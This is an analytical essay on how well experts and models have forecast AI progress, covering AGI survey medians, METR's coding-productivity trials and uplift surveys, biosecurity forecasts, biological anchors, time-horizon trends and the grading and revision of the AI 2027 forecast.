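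Driverless taxis have spread more slowly than experts predicted. In 2025 the panel's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030. The institute estimated their share at 0.27%, based on the about 250,000 rides a week that Waymo was giving in April 2025. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million a week, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If the total number of trips has not changed, that is about 0.5%. Waymo would have to grow about fourteenfold to reach the experts' figure for 2027, unless competitors provide many of the rides.

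Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027 by assuming that rides would double each year. Even this looks high, since Waymo's rides took about nineteen months to double. He thought the other experts had underestimated regulation and the physical work of expanding from city to city, and he warned that an accident could provoke a regulatory backlash. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. The company says nobody was hurt.

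Experts underestimated progress on tasks where AI could work on a computer and check its own answers, but overestimated it where a company needed vehicles, permits and customers. Raising every forecast would therefore have made the one about taxis less accurate.

### What the misses imply for AGI

In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the panel expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, provided it arrives before 2100. The median member of each group thought that 80% likely. Under the same condition, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

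On average, the same experts saw a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact on society would match or exceed that of technologies such as agriculture, the wheel and the Industrial Revolution. This is almost a direct forecast of transformative AI. It is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. Some panellists evidently expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

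That definition requires AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system that could prove any theorem would still fall short if it could not run a complicated project for a client. The date of AGI therefore depends on the occupation where AI progresses most slowly, and a breakthrough where progress is already fast does not bring it much closer. On this view, experts can be right about AGI in 2050 even if they were badly wrong about mathematics in 2026.

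AI progress beat Cotra's predictions by 30% to 50%. If it also outpaces experts' assumptions by that margin, AGI would arrive in the early 2040s instead of 2050, a wait of 16 to 18 years from 2026 rather than 24. This is considerably sooner, but it would not support some company leaders' predictions of AGI before 2030. Cotra thought that she should not mechanically raise her probabilities of much larger changes just because the easier milestones had come early.

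One weakness of this defence is that several of the panel's misses were much larger than 50%. Scores on the programming benchmark reached the level predicted for 2030 within weeks, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived while most experts still thought such help from AI unlikely before the 2030s. Some sceptics' stated reasons for expecting slow progress also turned out to be wrong. The mathematics of 2026 should greatly shorten the timelines of people who thought AGI was distant because language models could not produce original ideas, but it should have much less effect on those who thought so because ordinary jobs are messy and hard to check.

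The forecasts of 2050 and 2047 were also made before most of the evidence was available, because the survey closed on 11 May, before the olympiad and any of the Millennium results. Panellists were already raising their expectations. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely become a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. In 2025 superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall, but by the spring of 2026 they gave earlier dates for both AGI and the eight-hour time horizon.

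The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did change his mind because of the mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His date is two decades earlier than the panel's even though his standard is higher, since the best expert in a field is well above the 90th percentile.

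Others were less moved. On 27 November, two weeks after his essay and a week after the Riemann proof, Patel published a debate titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In it, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Patel and Erdil disagree partly about how far success in mathematics will carry over to other work. A mathematician can learn within a day whether a 17-million-line proof is correct, but a company may need months to learn whether an AI system has managed a project well, and an AI researcher has to wait for experiments to finish. If AI research proves nearly as easy to automate as mathematics, Patel's date will look more plausible and the panel's much less so.

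## Expert guesses at the results of experiments

Predicting the result of an experiment is a cleaner test of expert judgement than forecasting AGI. Researchers describe an experiment to experts, ask them to predict the result, and compare their predictions with the outcome. The outcome is a number available within months, which avoids a long wait and arguments over a vague definition. In the best-known example, economists and machine-learning experts predicted that AI tools would save programmers more than a third of their time, but the programmers took longer with the tools than without them.

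### METR's trial of AI coding tools

METR, the organisation that measures AI time horizons, ran the trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained more than a million lines of code (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

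The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, such as fixing bugs. The tasks took about two hours each. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, allowing it on 136 and forbidding it on 110. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Because METR fixed the list of tasks in advance, AI could not improve the result merely by producing more code. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks, and both can rise when developers write longer code or split jobs into smaller pieces.

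METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result of its trial. METR told them about the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, so they knew that these were not typical programmers. The economists predicted that allowing AI would cut completion times by 39%, the machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the developers themselves predicted 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The trial was too small to measure the slowdown precisely, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between a 38% reduction and this result.

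METR offered most of the experts up to $50 for an accurate forecast, reduced in proportion to the square of their error. They were predicting the ratio of time without AI to time with it, which turned out to be about 0.84. A predicted saving of 39% implies a ratio of 1.64, an error of 0.80, and a payment of 50 × (1 − 0.80²), or about $18. Someone who predicted no effect would have earned about $49. The rule was not strictly proper, because payments could not fall below zero, but that is unlikely to have led someone who expected a slowdown to predict a large saving.

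When the trial ended, the developers still thought that AI had cut their completion times by 20%. They misjudged AI's effect, but they predicted the length of individual tasks reasonably well. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

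- developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it did not help
- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI tools were unreliable
- the tools lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down

Several of these causes would be absent in much other programming. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before, but those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount.

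### The second experiment

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026, METR (2026) had data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows by itself that AI saved time.

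METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

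The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most, and METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than it estimated. A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, weakly supports this. It estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

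These results suggest that the experts may have expected a speedup too soon, though their forecasts were still wrong about the tools of early 2025. For the ten developers who took part twice, METR's estimate moved from a slowdown to a likely speedup in less than a year. But a saving of 38% is at the far end of the interval for that group.

### What people say about their own uplift

Randomised trials become harder to run as fewer people agree to work without AI, so most recent evidence comes from surveys. These surveys usually report uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up someone's work. An uplift of 2 means the work takes half as long.

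Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked three questions about how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of those questions, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR was measuring a slowdown, and predicted that it would make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

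Staff at AI companies report larger gains. In August 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers estimated that AI made them 50% more productive on average (Anthropic 2025). *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without any AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate their gains.

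Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the meaning of the fourfold figure is unclear. One straightforward reading is that AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do four hours of work in each hour would. If that were true, the post argues, AI progress would probably be much faster.

The table converts these figures, and the trial results, to the same scale.

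| Estimate | When | Method | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts' forecast for METR's first trial | Early 2025 | Forecast | 1.6 |
| Developers in the first trial | Early 2025 | Self-report | 1.25 |
| The same developers | Early 2025 | Random assignment | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, second experiment | From August 2025 | Random assignment | 1.2 |
| New developers, second experiment | From August 2025 | Random assignment | 1.04 |
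| Anthropic engineers and researchers | August 2025 | Self-report | 1.5 |
| METR survey, value of work | Early 2026 | Self-report | 1.4–2 |
| METR survey, speed | Early 2026 | Self-report | 3 |
| Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | Self-report | About 4 |

AI tools improved considerably over this period, so the later figures should be higher. But only the first trial both measured the effect and asked the same people to estimate it for the same work, and the measurement and the estimate fell on opposite sides of 1.

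### Why self-reports and measurements diverge

To estimate uplift, people have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, which they never observe. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its 2026 survey. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the bias METR found in 2025, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could find public examples of the work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated how much more valuable AI had made their work.

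Self-reports can also be too low. In an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, freelance programmers finished a simple, self-contained task 56% faster with AI but guessed the gain was only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Becker and colleagues describe the task as writing a very basic web server, something AI models will have seen many times in training.

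Another reason is that people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. In a note on measurement, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half making code changes, with each document or code change taking an hour. AI then halves the time needed for a code change. The old day's work of four documents and four code changes now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The engineer uses the time saved to make eight code changes instead of four. This new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 50%.

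Neither figure measures how much more the engineer's work is worth. If its value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The three measures differ more as AI improves. The last column of the table is calculated assuming that a code change used to take five hours and now takes one.

| What is compared | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
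|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Value of the work | +41% | +124% |
| Time needed for the new tasks | +50% | +200% |

People give the largest of these numbers when they look back over a month of AI-assisted work and estimate how long it would have taken by hand. Much of that work may be worth little. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for things that people do only because AI has made them easy. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff said that 27% of the work they did with AI would not otherwise have happened, including dashboards and other nice-to-have tools. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its 2026 poll by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway.

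In a study of recorded coding sessions, METR (2026) notes that people use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help most, so a tenfold time saving on those tasks doesn't show how much time AI would save on the rest of their work.

#### Inferring uplift from the amount of code

Counting code avoids asking people for their impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what it implies for researchers. In his simplest model,

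uplift = *M*^β,

where *M* is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. The model assumes that AI does not help with anything else. If *M* is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa set the share at one half because that was roughly the median answer when he asked people for a reasonable value. If the share were 30%, the same formula would give 1.9. His result barely depends on how easily coding can substitute for other research work, but it does depend on whether a line of code is still worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). After allowing for this, and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa gets an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1. His overall best guess is about 2.5. Some of his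 colleagues disagree with both his assumptions and his conclusion.

In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a doubling. This is consistent with Kwa's estimate, because AI research also needs computing power, which faster researchers do not provide. Under one formula that Kwa cites, speeding up researchers by a factor of 2.8 would speed up research as a whole by a factor of 1.8. Anthropic has also found that people cannot review code as quickly as AI now produces it.

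Evidence from outside the company is consistent with this. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a study by Demirer and colleagues in which AI coding tools increased individual code changes more than finished projects or releases. App marketplaces gained more new apps, but total app use did not rise to match. Some models of AI progress extrapolate from uplift figures, so their results depend heavily on which kind of figure they use.

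### A written test and a laboratory trial

Forecasters made the opposite error in a study of biosecurity. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this after 2030. The study reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert had put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level. By the experts' own estimates, the risk was therefore already 1.5% when they answered the survey, or soon would be.

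Experts expected AI to take longer to pass a difficult test than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help skilled people at work. Both mistakes would follow from assuming that passing a hard test is nearly the same as doing the job. Someone who assumes this will expect AI to need many years to pass the test, and any AI that scores well on tests to help a lot in practice.

A third study fits the pattern. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn basic laboratory techniques. Some could use AI and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report 77 forecasters' predictions of the share of novices who would complete all three main tasks.

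| Group | Predicted, internet only | Predicted, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. The virologists' largest mistake was expecting 30% of novices to succeed without AI, when only 6.6% did. They also expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The superforecasters may have scored better mainly because they had a more realistic idea of what novices can do.

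The percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the study cannot rule out a modest benefit, and Active Site found signs that AI helped with some individual steps. But the median forecast was clearly too high, because it implied about 20 successes in the group with AI.

### How far a few studies can support the pattern

Each of these studies has many forecasters but essentially one surprising result, so it can't show how often experts make such mistakes. Forecasters also predicted different things, a date for the virology question and the size of an effect for the trials. A forecaster can miss a date by years after only slightly misjudging how good AI already is. No group of experts made both kinds of forecast about the same AI system, which would be the obvious way to test the pattern.

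Experts show at most a tendency to underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical benefits. They were too optimistic about driverless taxis and METR's trial, but the freelance programmers in the Copilot trial underestimated a practical benefit. Respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 expected too high a score on one software benchmark and too little revenue for AI companies, which is a rough measure of how useful customers find AI.

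Trials may also understate what AI can do for people who know how to use it. METR (2026), written by one of the organisers of the laboratory trial, notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the AI models could have used pictures to help diagnose problems. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which AI companies released four new leading models. Trials therefore measure the practical benefits of old systems, while anyone can run a written test on a new model within days. This delay may explain part of the apparent difference between tests and practice.

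The laboratory study may eventually provide a better check. After learning the result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. They expected the success rate to roughly double in five years but stay well below the 27% they had first predicted for 2025 models. If AI's usefulness to novices grows as quickly as its usefulness to METR's returning developers seems to have grown, the new forecasts will be too low.

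## Forecasts built from trends and models

Some forecasters predict when advanced AI will arrive by choosing a quantity that has grown steadily, estimating the level it must reach, and calculating when it will get there. Other people can check the calculation and change its assumptions, which they cannot do with a survey answer. But the forecaster still has to judge which quantity matters and how much of it is enough, and these judgements can change the date more than the data do.

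### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report estimating when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI system. Her method, "biological anchors", has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs. Cotra's central estimate was about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. A brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while a person grows up (10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years). All the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹. Most of the other anchors fall in between and assume an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain that needs far more training than a child does.
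3. Project how much computation a developer could buy each year, given the price of hardware, the efficiency of training algorithms and the largest sum anyone would spend.
4. Weight the anchors by plausibility and find the year by which the developer has a 50% chance of being able to afford enough.

The median forecast for transformative AI was 2052. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI could be less capable than she had assumed and still be transformative.

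Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation too differently to infer much about one from the other. Moravec had also started from the brain's computing power and arrived at 2010. The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the date depends heavily on how they are weighted, which is a matter of judgement.

The blogger Scott Alexander later criticised the third step in a retrospective, which a reader quoted under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading post. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of hardware, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Her estimate came mainly from one paper about progress on a single image-recognition task.

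Suppose, in round numbers, that in 2020 a transformative system needed ten billion times as much computation as anyone could afford, that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, and that spending grows by 40% a year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, affordable computation grows 2.4-fold a year (1.3 × 1.4 × 1.3) and closes the gap in 2047. If algorithms improve by 200% a year, it grows 5.5-fold a year and closes the gap in 2034. An error in this one input can therefore move the forecast date by 13 years, even if the assumptions about the brain are correct.

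### How METR measures time horizons

Computing power is a weak indicator of what an AI system can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a more direct measure, the time horizon.

METR first pays skilled programmers to attempt each task in a large set, usually about four people per task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on each task, typically six times, and checks for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

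ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α − β log₂ *t*

The 50% horizon, the time at which *p* is one half, is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. The people METR times don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and somebody familiar with the code might need much less time. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

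### How quickly the horizon doubles

METR originally reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and published new estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last column of the table extends each of the new trends for a year from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late 2025.

| Trend since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Implied horizon in late 2026 |
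|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

Someone extrapolating in January 2026 could therefore have defended any forecast from 19 to 93 hours. METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so the trend since 2023 came closest. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks again.

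Cotra, who now works at METR, first guessed too low and then probably too high. In mid-January she guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. A few weeks later METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

The acceleration is unlikely to result from METR's choice of tasks. *METR Time Horizons* notes that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

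### Why the measure weakens as tasks get longer

METR had few long tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, so the tasks revealed little about its limits. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as already "nearly saturated", and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

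Errors in the human task times affect individual time horizons more than they affect the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for such errors in various ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. He could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and progress has been faster than the chart shows.

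Increasing task length by the same factor does not always require the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steeply. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range as their time horizons grew from 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, 2023) to 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025). This may explain some of the faster growth in those years, but it can't explain why growth stayed fast afterwards.

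Cotra doubts that very long tasks are a distinct kind of work. A month-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, though several people can't usefully split the debugging of one small program. If long projects could always be divided into shorter jobs, AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, and a longer horizon would mean nothing. Cotra thinks they probably can't always be, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead.

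The largest doubt is whether the time horizon applies to ordinary work. Most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

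In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at 3.6 months each would put AI's performance on real research work a year and a half behind the extrapolation. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

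### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate programming in early 2027 and become far better than people at all mental work within about a year. The scenario is somewhat faster than its authors expected. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 when the work began but 2028 by publication, and the others had later dates. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Slower progress than the scenario describes would not by itself show that its authors were wrong.

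In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained the calculation behind the AI 2027 forecast. He and his coauthors extrapolated METR's time horizon and guessed how long a horizon AI would need to replace human programmers. They forecast the step from there to superintelligence separately. Lifland gave a 45% weight to steady exponential growth, 45% to growth in which each doubling comes faster than the last, and 10% to slower growth.

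His main argument for accelerating growth is that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. He also thinks someone who can complete a 100-year project already has nearly all the skills needed for a 500-year one.

If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it, then *n* doublings take

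*d*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*) months,

and the horizon becomes infinite after *d* / (1 − *r*) months. With a first doubling of 4 months, that takes 40 months if *r* is 0.9 and 33 years if *r* is 0.99. But the first five doublings take 16 months in one case and 20 in the other, a difference that is hard to detect with measurements as noisy as METR's. The authors apply the same idea to computing power and better algorithms instead of months, since they expect spending to slow, but the difficulty is the same.

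Lifland considers this one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other is that people disagree widely about how long a time horizon AI needs to replace programmers. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his figure from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he was then using, this change of opinion alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

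### How *AI 2027* has scored

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

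The authors' prediction for the coding benchmark was far too high. They expected models to gain 13 points over the best score at the time, which was 72%, but models gained only 2.5. The authors also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. Their estimates of that speedup for the end of the year were close to what they had assumed for the start of the scenario.

Their grade for the time horizon depends on which of their own curves they use. The graph they published in 2025 contained an error and showed faster growth than their model produced. The 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published curve and 1.04 times the pace predicted by the corrected one. The corrected curve is a fairer test of the model, but readers in 2025 saw only the published one.

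The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on pace. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of AI's abilities, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, which gives a lower grade.

By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. However, they had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, so some of the improvement may come from the change in what they counted. They named public attention to AI as their biggest error because their chosen survey measure showed no increase,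 though they thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. The scenario had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen.

Outside assessments of the AI 2027 scenario vary widely. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found AI only about a month behind the scenario, but it covered the earliest and easiest predictions. Naam found the scenario's task lengths to be more than 100 times as long as the figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario predicted revenue and the general course of events well, but it was much less accurate about how much work AI can do unaided, which matters more for its central claim.

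Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) has a similar record. He expected effective computing power, which includes better algorithms, to grow about tenfold a year, and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Nathan Delisle audited the essay after a year and found growth roughly on that pace. Investment has since run ahead of Aschenbrenner's projections, but in March 2026 Jamie Harris put revenue at no more than about $60 billion a year, compared with $100 billion in the essay. Aschenbrenner also wrongly predicted that open models would fade. In mid-2026 the best Chinese ones were only months behind the leaders. His predictions of AGI and of an American government AI project aren't due yet.

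### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Model, the successor to the *AI 2027* calculation, forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. A leading company with this AI would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stopped relying on time horizons alone because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI increases programmers' productivity.

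Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. If uplift is *u* today, the Automated Coder requires *U*, and each doubling takes *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028.

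The doubling time is uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest an uplift that rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would be a doubling about every two months. Adjusting for Claude Mythos Preview being ahead of the company's usual trend gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers. A doubling time of 3.5 months would shorten the wait to 15 months, with the Automated Coder arriving in November 2027.

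The starting uplift matters even more, and surveys and trials give different values for it. The table uses 1.2, METR's estimate for the returning developers in its second experiment, and 4, the figure Anthropic's research staff reported.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
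| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The target affects the date much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. This is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where disagreement about the target can change the date by years.

The authors also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he chose the settings for all three, and the authors concede that they may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their existing views. This makes the agreement weaker evidence.

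### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later the authors brought their dates forward again, mainly because of a METR report, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had examined Anthropic's research from inside the company and concluded that AI there was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

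Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even under the fastest settings of their August model, the chance of such a speedup by November had been below 4%. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027.

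That is a large change to base on evidence few people can see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's share of it would be only about 1.2, the same as the authors' estimate for May.

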